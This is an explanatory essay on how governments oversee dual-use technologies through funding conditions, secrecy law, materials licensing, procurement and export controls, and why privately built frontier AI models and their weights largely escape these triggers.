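# Commercial AI development and the limits of dual-use oversight

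## What is a dual-use technology, and how have governments overseen such technologies?

A dual-use technology has ordinary civilian uses but can also serve military or harmful purposes. Examples include nuclear reactors, industrial chemistry, machine tools and the genetic engineering of viruses. Governments have seldom banned such technologies outright, because their civilian uses are too valuable. Instead, they have applied rules at particular stages, such as when research receives a grant or a shipment crosses a border. A condition that brings an activity under a set of rules is called a trigger, and an activity that meets no trigger is not covered, however dangerous it is.

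Political debate now treats artificial intelligence as a dual-use technology too. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, called powerful general-purpose models "dual-use foundation models", partly because they might help someone make a biological weapon. *Double-edged tech*, a brief from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, notes that the EU's AI Act does not use the term. Such models are now more often called frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, and anyone who has the weights and the model's architecture can run it. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is called open-weight. Private companies build nearly all frontier models, so it matters a good deal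 which oversight triggers a private company can set off.

### Two meanings of "dual-use"

In export law, "dual-use" refers to civilian and military use. The US controls exports of dual-use goods through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. BIS's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines a dual-use item as one with both civil applications and applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. A standard example is the triggered spark gap, a fast high-voltage switch. Hospitals use it in machines that break up kidney stones, and a bomb-maker can use it to fire the detonators of a nuclear weapon. The concern is that someone other than a hospital might get the switch, so the fitting rule is to require a licence to export it.

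Research policy also uses "dual-use" for work that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, whether or not it has a military use. US policy long applied the label "dual-use research of concern" (DURC) to life-science research whose results someone could directly misuse to do serious harm. Under the official wording, reproduced in the University of Maine's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*, those results include knowledge and information as well as products. In 2011 a US-funded team led by the virologist Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use as a model for humans. The team wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in the wild, but the altered virus could escape from the laboratory, or someone else could use the published method to make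 it. Export licences don't address the risk of an escape at home, so the appropriate rule is to review such an experiment before it starts.

Both senses can apply to the same work. Dutch officials required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his manuscript to the American journal *Science* because they held that the text contained controlled technology. The label also does not match the exact scope of the law in either field. The EAR, for example, apply to some purely commercial items with no obvious military use, according to the University of Washington's *Dual-Use* guidance for researchers. The Centre for Future Generations regards the variety of definitions as an obstacle to international agreement on AI. This seems right, because two governments can both call a technology dual-use but have quite different rules in mind.

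### Conditions on public funding

Governments can set terms for the research they fund. The US has overseen dangerous biology mainly in this way since 2012, when federal agencies began reviewing the projects they funded on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. Further policies followed in 2014 and 2017, and in May 2024 the Biden administration issued a single policy to replace them, effective 6 May 2025. The day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office, states that the order required agencies to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

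The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, supersedes the 2024 policy and its predecessors and drops "dual use research of concern" (DURC) as a category. Federal agencies may not fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and that could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making the agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Agencies also may not fund life-science research in countries of concern, or research abroad by institutions or individuals of concern. The policy drops the earlier lists of pathogens, so any biological agent can now fall under the definition.

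Projects that only might meet the definition can still receive funding. The lead scientist attests in writing whether the project could meet it. If it could, the scientist and a review body at the institution, with at least five expert members, prepare a risk-benefit assessment and a plan to prevent the prohibited outcomes. A single government-wide board then makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable, and the funding agency decides. If a project turns out to meet the definition after the award, the scientist must stop work immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours.

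The penalties for a breach are mostly financial. The agency can revoke the grant and bar the recipient from federal life-science funds for up to five years, and it may hold the institution responsible for one employee's actions. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, also lists possible liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from people who obtained its money by false statements.

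The policy has limited reach beyond federally funded projects. An institution that takes any federal life-science money must check all its life-science research against the definitions, including privately sponsored work, and must report potentially dangerous projects to its main funding agency each year. An institution that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, and is warned that failing to do so may count against it if it later seeks federal funds or contracts. The drafters concede in a footnote that stopping all such research would take new legislation. They also excluded purely computational work from the prohibition, even the use of software to design new biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved.

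Funding conditions can also affect the companies that supply funding recipients. By 13 July 2027, recipients of federal funds must buy their synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that adhere to a national screening policy, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of regulatory changes. This gives DNA manufacturers a commercial reason to comply, even if they have never applied for a grant.

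For now, the new regime is closer to a freeze than a working system. A National Institutes of Health (NIH) notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keeps all research the agency had already flagged on hold until it sets its own requirements. One passage of the policy itself gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance and another gives them 120, so the deadline is either mid-January 2027 or 17 November 2026. NIH is using the 120-day deadline. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School still had the policy on its watchlist of future changes and reported no NIH guidance.

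Microbiologists think the definition is too broad. In *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, the American Society for Microbiology warns that shutting down the listed kinds of research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Because funding triggers the policy, it may stop too much research in a university laboratory and has almost no control over a private one next door.

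### Secrecy law

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, instead controls information based on its subject. The Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified.

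Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whether its author works in a federal laboratory or a garage, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". Ordinary classified information becomes secret only when an official decides that it should be, and as a rule the government must own it, control it or have had it produced. Of all the instruments described here, the Restricted Data rule has the fewest conditions. It applies without a grant, sale or shipment because it depends only on subject matter, but it covers a narrow range of subjects. A separate law lets officials impose secrecy orders on patent applications in any field.

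The Department of Energy decides which data to release, jointly with the Pentagon when the data mainly concern the military use of atomic weapons. Passing on Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help a foreign nation carries up to ten years in prison, or up to life if the person intends that result. The government can also ask a court to block publication, as it did in 1979 when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print a journalist's account of how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist had pieced the account together from unclassified sources and interviews, but a federal judge blocked the article. The government dropped the case about six months later, after others had printed similar material, so no appeals court decided whether the born-secret rule is compatible with the First Amendment.

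### Control of materials and facilities

The same Act also controls materials and facilities, because making a nuclear weapon takes more than knowledge. A private company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, to possess special nuclear material or to build and run a reactor or an enrichment plant. NRC staff review the design before construction and the plant before it operates, then inspect it for as long as it runs. The NRC can fine the licence holder or revoke the licence, and wilful violations can be crimes.

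Internationally, the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires all its members except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors compare a state's declared stocks of nuclear material with what they measure on site, and aim to detect promptly if a "significant quantity" goes missing. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, roughly what a first bomb might take. If the agency's board finds a state in non-compliance, it reports the state to the UN Security Council.

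Chemicals are harder to police because industry uses poisons in bulk. Phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, is now used to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals of concern into three schedules, broadly according to how much peaceful use they have. States may make nerve agents such as sarin only in small amounts and for purposes such as medical research and protection against chemical weapons. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year must declare it through its government, and one that makes more than 200 tonnes is subject to inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Any toxic chemical, listed or not, counts as a weapon under the treaty if its holder intends to use it as one. Companies that break the rules face prosecution in their own countries. A state that breaks them can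 lose its rights in the OPCW, and in grave cases the members refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

A treaty bans biological weapons, but biology has no inspectorate of this kind. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program requires anyone who holds a listed pathogen, such as the anthrax bacterium, to register with the health or agriculture department. The requirement is based on possession, so it applies regardless of who funds the work. The US government left this program in place in July 2026.

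### Procurement and weapons testing

When a government buys a technology, it can write its requirements into the contract. The defence ministry's decision to buy a system or put it into service triggers oversight. In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon office independent of the armed services, oversees trials of major weapons under realistic conditions. By law, a major programme may not go beyond a small initial production run until those trials are complete and the Director has reported on them.

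Lawyers examine new weapons as well. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that are party to the Protocol to determine whether a new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt would violate international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews the legality of new weapons under its own directives.

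A contractor whose product fails the Pentagon's tests can lose the payment, the contract and the right to bid for others. These penalties have a strong effect on a firm that depends on defence orders, but little on one with plenty of other customers and none on a company that never bids. They also apply only to what the Pentagon buys, so its testers have no say if the contractor sells a similar product to the public.

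### Export licensing

Export controls apply to private firms regardless of who paid for the research. The United States has three main systems of export control. The State Department controls arms exports, the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission control nuclear exports, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates most other exports, including dual-use goods, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

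An exporter under the US Export Administration Regulations first classifies its own product against the Commerce Control List. The University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items* sets out the list's ten categories, which run from nuclear items through electronics and computers to propulsion systems and space vehicles. The exporter then considers where the product is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. If the combination requires a licence, the firm applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which consults the departments of Defense, State and Energy before deciding. An item that isn't on the list can still need a licence because of its end use or end user, under a "catch-all control". Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export".

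The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover arms and the technical data behind them. The State Department applies these rules to items on the US Munitions List and requires a licence or an exemption for exports to practically every destination. Manufacturers of listed articles must register with the department even if they never export anything. Each wilful violation of either set of rules carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also impose civil fines without a criminal case, and can bar a company from exporting altogether, which many firms fear more.

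The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls among 42 participating states, because a licence requirement in one country achieves little if a competitor in another will ship the same machine. It began work in 1996 as successor to the committee through which the United States and its allies had kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Participating states agree by consensus on a list of munitions and a list of dual-use goods and technologies, write the lists into their own laws, and decide on each licence themselves. The EU implements the dual-use list through Regulation 2021/821, and national authorities issue most of the licences. Wassenaar has no inspectors and no penalties of its own. Its list and the EU's both cover software but, as the Centre for Future Generations notes, exclude software that is "generally available to the public".

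### Instruments and triggers

| Instrument | Trigger | Stage | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy on high-risk life-science research (2026, successor to the DURC policies) | Federal life-science funding | Research, before and during the project | Funding agency, advised by a government-wide review board |
| Restricted Data (Atomic Energy Act) | Content of the information, whoever produced it | From the moment the information exists | Department of Energy, in part with the Pentagon |
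| Nuclear licensing (Atomic Energy Act) | Possession of nuclear material; building or running a plant | Construction, production, use | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Nuclear safeguards (Non-Proliferation Treaty) | Nuclear material in a member state without recognised nuclear weapons | Production, storage, use | IAEA |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Listed chemicals above set amounts; any toxic chemical held as a weapon | Production, possession, transfer, use | OPCW and national authorities |
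| Federal Select Agent Program | Possession of a listed pathogen or toxin | Research, storage, transfer | US health and agriculture departments |
| Procurement, weapons testing and legal review | Decision to develop, buy or field a system | Development, acquisition, entry into service | Defence ministry; in the US also the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation |
| EAR | Export, re-export or deemed export of a listed item, or of any covered item for a controlled end use or end user | Transfer | BIS |
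| ITAR | Manufacture or export of a listed defence article; export of its technical data | Production (registration), transfer (licence) | State Department |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Entry on a list agreed by consensus | Transfer | Each participating state, under its own law |

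## Why did AI develop outside these structures?

A US company can train a frontier model with its own money on commercially available chips, and sell access to domestic customers, while setting off almost none of the triggers described above. Lawmakers wrote the older rules around grants, secrets, dangerous materials, weapons purchases and shipments abroad, and a company can build a commercial model without any of these. Commercial AI therefore fell outside most of the rules without any legislature deciding to exempt it.

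### The five triggers applied to a private AI company

Funding conditions do not apply to a company that pays for its own research. Even a federal grant would change little, because the July 2026 policy on life-science research excludes nearly all purely computational work. An AI company that takes federal life-science money would have to review any laboratory experiments that test its model's answers about viruses, but not the training of the model.

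Secrecy law is the only one of these instruments that a company can trigger by itself, on its own servers. Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it exists, so a model that worked out a usable detail of a warhead could in principle generate classified information. But this rule covers only nuclear matters, not methods of breaking into computer networks or making toxins, and officials ordinarily cannot classify a private company's own work. A patent secrecy order could apply to such a method only if the company applied for a patent.

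Training a model also takes chips, electricity and data rather than controlled materials such as uranium, nerve agents or listed pathogens. A company needs no federal licence to own AI chips in any quantity. A data centre needs planning permission and a grid connection, but the officials who grant them do not ask what the computers will train. The US government restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but that rule controls shipments rather than possession. President Biden's 2023 executive order came closest to a materials rule for AI. It required companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations (individual calculations) and any very large computing cluster, though they did not need permission for either. The requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order.

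Procurement rules start to apply when a defence ministry decides to buy a model. By then the commercial developer has usually finished it and may have sold it to millions of people. The ministry's tests and contract terms cover only the version it buys, no matter how much its forces come to depend on the developer.

Under export licensing rules, a company that trains and sells AI at home exports nothing unless it shows controlled technology to a foreign employee, which counts as a deemed export. That exception could matter a good deal in this industry, since temporary visa holders earned 61% of US doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). Whether a company needs a licence still depends on whether the regulations cover the model or method.

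An AI company that sells only in its home country and avoids nuclear weapons design and dangerous pathogens may not trigger dual-use oversight until a government wants to buy its product. Privacy, copyright and consumer law still apply to it, and legislators have begun to write laws for frontier models, but the five older instruments do not regulate AI the way they regulate reactors or nerve agents.

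### Who pays and who builds

In the 1960s the US government paid for most of the country's research and development (R&D). Its share fell from 67% in 1964 to 18% in 2022, while the business share rose from 31% to 75%, according to *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025) from NCSES, the federal office for science statistics. The office's yearly figures show that business first outspent the government in 1980, so companies had been the main funders for decades before anyone built a large language model.

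The 18% figure overstates how much the government's role shrank, because it includes product development, which companies dominate. For research alone, the federal share fell from 45% in 2010 to 34% in 2022, according to NCSES, even though federal research spending rose from $78 billion to $85 billion. The government was still the largest funder of basic research in 2024, with 40% of the total. It funds a good deal of the science but much less of the product development that frontier models come from.

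| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | 2026 |
| All US R&D, from every source of funds | $993 billion (estimate) | 2024 |
| Federal R&D obligations, all fields | $194 billion | Fiscal year 2024 |
| R&D on AI by US businesses | $65 billion | 2023 |

The capital spending total comes from *Follow the CAPEX*, by the technology analyst Fitzgerald (2026), which adds up the companies' own guidance: about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, gives a similar total and says it is nearly three times the level of two years earlier. The other figures in the table come from the National Science Board.

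The four companies therefore plan to spend more than three and a half times what the federal government committed to R&D in all fields, including defence and medicine. Their capital spending goes on buildings and chips, many of which serve ordinary cloud customers, while R&D money also pays for salaries and experiments. But federal AI research is only part of the $194 billion, so the gap in AI funding is probably wider. The companies are also taking risks that a public agency would need an appropriation to take. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

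Private companies also build most of the notable models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, uses a list of notable models that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. Of the 95 models on the list for 2025, industry produced 87, or 91.6%. Companies and universities produced five together, universities produced one alone, and two came from elsewhere. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. The list doesn't include every model, but only a very different selection would remove industry's large majority.

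Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity is 17.1 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on a standard Nvidia data-centre chip, and has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. It attributes the growth mainly to the largest cloud companies. It does not separate government computers from private ones, so it is clearer that the state's share is shrinking than how large that share is.

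There is less data on where researchers work, but a rough guide is the share of US R&D carried out by businesses, which was 77% in 2024 according to the National Science Board. Nationality is part of the reason. About three-quarters of visa holders who earn science and engineering doctorates in the US are still there five years later. A US security clearance normally requires citizenship, so classified government laboratories generally cannot hire these people immediately, while companies can hire most of them.

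In *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, an essay for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, Kim (2026) also points to timing. The state invested in the early internet first because private investors could not tell whether it would be profitable. With machine learning, investors saw the commercial value early, and a few technology firms already had the data and the programmers.

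The American pattern does not hold in China. Quartz, summarising the AI Index, reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but notes that Chinese government funds have invested an estimated $184 billion in AI firms since 2000. A private Chinese developer may have the state as an investor, which gives Beijing a means of influence that Washington mostly lacks.

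### What is different about the technology

Money explains why companies lead the field, but the older controls are so hard to extend to them partly because of the models themselves.

An order for hundreds of triggered spark gaps looks suspicious to an export official because a hospital needs only a handful for its kidney-stone machines. Officials get no such clue from orders for a general-purpose AI model, since the same weights can draft a contract, repair a hospital's software and search for a way into a power company's network. The model has no separate military version that officials could license while leaving the civilian one alone.

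Developers also cannot specify in advance everything a model will be able to do. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts its data well, and particular skills emerge in the process. Grogan (2026) points out in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a preprint on the AI industry, that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could perform new tasks without specific training for them. Kim describes the path of the technology as "discovered, not designed". This matters for any rule that requires a review before work begins. Ron Fouchier's team could have told a reviewer beforehand that it wanted a bird flu virus to spread through the air. A company planning a training run can predict the model's general performance fairly well, but specific dangerous skills much less well.

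Developers can also change a model's abilities after the main training run by training it further on selected tasks, letting it reason for longer before answering, or connecting it to other software. Grogan cites GPT-5, released in 2025, which outperformed GPT-4.5 even though OpenAI used less computing for its initial training. A threshold based on training computation, like the one in Biden's order, could miss a model improved in these ways.

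Model weights are also harder to track than nuclear material because they can be copied. If eight kilograms of plutonium leave a store, inspectors can detect the loss because the measurements no longer match the books. Someone can copy a model's weights in minutes and leave the originals in place, so nothing is missing. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can count the copies. Running a large model still takes expensive computers, so a stolen copy is less useful to a lone criminal than to a government or a large company.

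Finally, the basic methods were public long before governments thought of restricting them. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. The Chinese company DeepSeek published technical reports describing the techniques that made its models cheap to train. Grogan concludes from DeepSeek's success that frontier training no longer requires enormous sums. The largest companies' spending plans suggest otherwise, although part of that money pays for running models rather than training them.

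Companies have since become more secretive. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their most resource-intensive models or of the data used to train them. This secrecy protects trade secrets but also leaves officials with less information, while the methods published earlier remain available to everyone.

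### Defence money in early AI research

The state did support AI's early development. Grogan argues that AI was a public research investment, like nuclear physics, and credits the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the National Science Foundation and public universities. He is broadly right, but his earliest example, the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, is a poor one. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for it, and the Pentagon did not set up DARPA, then called ARPA, until 1958. From the 1960s, ARPA paid for much of the AI research at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

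This money gave the government little lasting control over AI. The researchers published most of their results, and grant conditions bind the laboratory that accepts the money, not a company that uses those results decades later. ARPA also funded the early internet, but Kim describes how federal agencies defined the protocols that computers use to exchange data, and private firms later had to build on them. Companies designed today's frontier models without a comparable public framework. Funding conditions could still apply to AI research in universities, but universities on their own produced only one of the notable models of 2025.

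### Private contractors in nuclear weapons and aircraft

Private firms built dangerous technologies before AI. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, that made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb, and Boeing and Lockheed have made military aircraft for generations. AI therefore cannot differ from these technologies merely because companies employ its engineers.

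At Hanford, the government owned the site, the reactors and the plutonium, and it told DuPont what to make. Military aircraft makers build to the specifications of a government customer that can cancel the order. Much federal funding for company research still follows this pattern. The Defense Department provided 80% of federal R&D funds for business in fiscal year 2024, according to the National Science Board.

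Airliners are a closer comparison because manufacturers design them for commercial customers, largely at their own expense, but an airline cannot put a new design into passenger service in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified it. AI companies developed without a government customer to set specifications or an authority that had to approve their products. They chose what to build and sold it mainly to businesses and the public.

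### The recombinant DNA precedent

The history of genetic engineering suggests that the gap in oversight of private research predates AI. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some feared they might make a harmless bacterium dangerous, and in 1974 a group of leading researchers called for a pause on certain experiments. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to work out safety rules, and NIH issued guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines graded experiments by risk, set levels of laboratory containment to match, and prohibited the most dangerous work.

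The 1976 NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research bound only institutions that took federal money. Genentech, one of the first genetic engineering companies, opened the same year and had no legal duty to follow them. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 to extend the rules to industry but passed none. Companies generally promised to comply anyway, and NIH set up a voluntary scheme to review their plans. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance in 1977 that applied to every laboratory in the city, whoever funded it.

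The gap for private laboratories is therefore about half a century old, and the July 2026 policy does not close it, but more work now falls into it. In 1976 universities and public institutes did nearly all recombinant DNA research, so a rule tied to federal grants reached most of the field. The same rule applied to AI in 2025 would have reached very few of the notable models, even if every university involved had taken federal money.

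Biotechnology companies also had to go through regulatory review before they could sell many of their products. In 1982, for example, the Food and Drug Administration approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria. When genetically modified crops arrived in the 1990s, Kim notes, governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks and who had to demonstrate safety. Even if a private laboratory's research escaped review, regulators reviewed the resulting drug or crop before it reached the market. Companies released general-purpose AI models to the public without any equivalent approval.

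### Is the gap permanent?

Kim calls the present situation a "governance vacuum". In her view, the state could govern the internet because it had helped build the foundations, but it played no such part in AI, so it has less influence over the technology and knows less about where it is going. She argues that nuclear and aerospace programmes had goals that institutions could plan around, whereas the direction of AI depends on choices that nobody has made yet.

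This overstates the break. Businesses were funding more R&D than the government by 1980, and private firms led the development of the personal computer and the smartphone. Kim also argues that a state cannot easily steer a technology that has no settled direction, yet she recommends the approach that governments took to modified crops. She would set conditions on the use of AI in public services and critical infrastructure, and transparency standards for training. Officials can set such conditions without knowing how AI will develop, so the vacuum may be easier to fill than she suggests, at least once a model is in public use. Her proposals would do less to address internal deployment, when a company uses a model itself before releasing it.

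Grogan takes almost the opposite view. He argues that every dual-use technology that changes the balance of power between states eventually comes under government authority, whether it began in public or private hands. His precedents are nuclear energy, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and encryption. As evidence that AI is following them, he cites the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to designate Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use.

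His claim is limited to national security applications. Procurement law already let a government decide, as a customer, which models its own forces may use. That power does not give it control over what a company trains or sells to everyone else.

Encryption is also a poor precedent for his case. The US government long treated strong encryption software as a munition, and in the 1990s it promoted a system that would have let officials obtain the keys. Programmers spread the software around the world anyway. By 2000 the government had abandoned that system and relaxed most of its export limits on commercial encryption. It has kept far more control over nuclear technology, which needs scarce materials and large plants.

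AI resembles both. Model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, but training a frontier model requires vast numbers of advanced chips, and Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading ones. If these precedents are any guide, governments have a better chance of controlling the training of new frontier models than of recalling models whose weights are already public.

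## Do export controls cover AI models?

Export licensing comes closer to covering an AI company's ordinary business than the other older instruments do, since the company may install its model in a data centre abroad or sell access to foreign customers. As of December 2026, US rules control the advanced chips used to train and run frontier models, but the control lists contain no entry for the models' weights. A model can still need a licence because of what its developer built it to do or who will receive it.

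### How an item comes under control

The simplest way to control an export is to list it with technical parameters. A machine tool, for instance, needs a licence if it cuts more precisely than the limit in its entry.

Export controls can cover software that is "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. A program that guides a listed machine tool to the precision for which the tool is controlled would qualify, even if no entry describes the program.

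Export law defines technology as the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The controls cover technology only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance. For a listed machine tool, that would include the calibration method that gives the tool its precision, but not a textbook on metal cutting.

Software or technology that meets none of these tests can still fall under a catch-all control if it is going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or to a military user in a country under a UN arms embargo. The US version also covers military-intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

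Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argues that AI algorithms, training data and finished models could all count as software or technology under export controls. But governments disagree about how strictly to read the term "specially designed", and some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters. Officials also find it hard to detect transfers made over the internet, because they don't pass through customs.

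### Three models put to the tests

Suppose a US company wants to send the weights of a general chatbot to a data centre in Germany. No list entry describes the weights, and the developer trained the model for any task that involves text, not for a listed item. The chatbot might help an engineer design missiles, but it is hardly "required", since the engineer can reach the controlled performance without it. Brockmann similarly thinks that basic machine-learning algorithms are too widely useful to count as "required" in most cases. The catch-all applies only if the company knows, or has reason to know, that a weapons programme will use the model. The company has no such reason if the data centre has ordinary customers, so it can send the weights without a licence.

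The chatbot's weights are still "subject to the EAR", meaning the regulations apply to them even though no list entry does. The company may not send them to an embargoed country such as Iran. The Commerce Department can also impose a new licence requirement by writing to the company, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

Suppose a defence contractor trains a model on drone footage in which analysts have labelled tanks and radars, so that a weapon's fire-control system can choose targets. Fire-control systems appear on both the Wassenaar and the US munitions lists, and the contractor designed the model for such a system. It therefore needs a licence to export the model, which in the United States the State Department issues under ITAR. The training data may need a licence too. Raw footage has many uses, but Brockmann points out that selecting and labelling it makes its purpose clearer. Many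 arms makers compile their own data sets, which gives officials better evidence of what the data is for.

If a weapons contractor buys an off-the-shelf program that counts vehicles in car parks, the program needs no munitions licence until someone adapts it for a weapon. Brockmann concedes that export controls could not cover every such product without seriously disrupting trade.

The EAR exclude published software and technology, so they do not cover a published open-weight model. Even the catch-all does not apply, although separate rules prohibit Americans from knowingly helping a foreign weapons programme. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* cites a Reuters report that research institutions linked to the Chinese army had built a military intelligence tool on Meta's Llama model. Because Meta had published the model's weights, it needed no export licence to make them available to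 those institutions.

### Published information and basic research

The EAR treat information as published if the public can obtain it without restrictions on sharing it, for example from an open website. ITAR's definition is narrower and depends on particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and university research. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that both exempt such information because controlling what is already widely available would be futile and would restrict legitimate research and public debate.

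A separate exemption covers basic research, which the Wassenaar Arrangement defines as work done mainly to gain new knowledge rather than for a specific practical aim. The American version covers research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, provided the researchers have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons, so a company laboratory can qualify. A Dutch court rejected a claim to the exemption in 2013, when Ron Fouchier's employer invoked it for his bird flu manuscript, but an appeal court later set that ruling aside on procedural grounds.

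These exemptions apply to most AI work, including academic papers, shared algorithms, public data sets and open-weight models. They do not apply to the weights of a closed frontier model, which the developer keeps secret for commercial reasons. Those weights are free of routine licensing only because no entry on the control list covers them, and BIS can add one whenever it chooses. As companies publish less of their research, the exemptions apply to less of it.

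### The list entry for model weights

BIS was slow to list any AI software. In 2018 Congress told the executive branch to identify and control "emerging" technologies, and officials named AI as a candidate. But Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, found that officials put most of their effort into hardware and wrote only narrow controls on software. One rule, from January 2020, covered software for training neural networks to analyse satellite images and similar data.

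In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a control list entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025), these would have been the first US export controls on model weights.

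The rule required a licence to send such weights to any country. An exception let companies from a group of allied and partner countries receive them without a licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 members of that group besides the United States, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. A related provision extended the control to weights that a foreign company had trained abroad on advanced US chips.

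The control exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one. This was sensible, since licensing a model achieves little if a buyer can download a better one. But the control would have covered fewer closed models each time someone released a stronger open-weight model. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the exclusion left most open-source AI development outside the export regime.

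On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and not enforce it. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. But BIS did not remove the entry from the regulations until a new rule on chips took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS says it never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so nobody knows how well a licence requirement for weights would have worked.

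### Controls on chips

Chips are easier to control than weights, because a buyer cannot copy them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, using a measure called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

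Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse licences to sell advanced computing chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processor and more memory, qualifies, but the newer B200 does not.

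The conditions protect American customers as well as national security. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any US order, and it may ship no more than half as many units to China and Macau as it has shipped to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The buyer must screen its own customers, so that a banned company cannot use the chips remotely.

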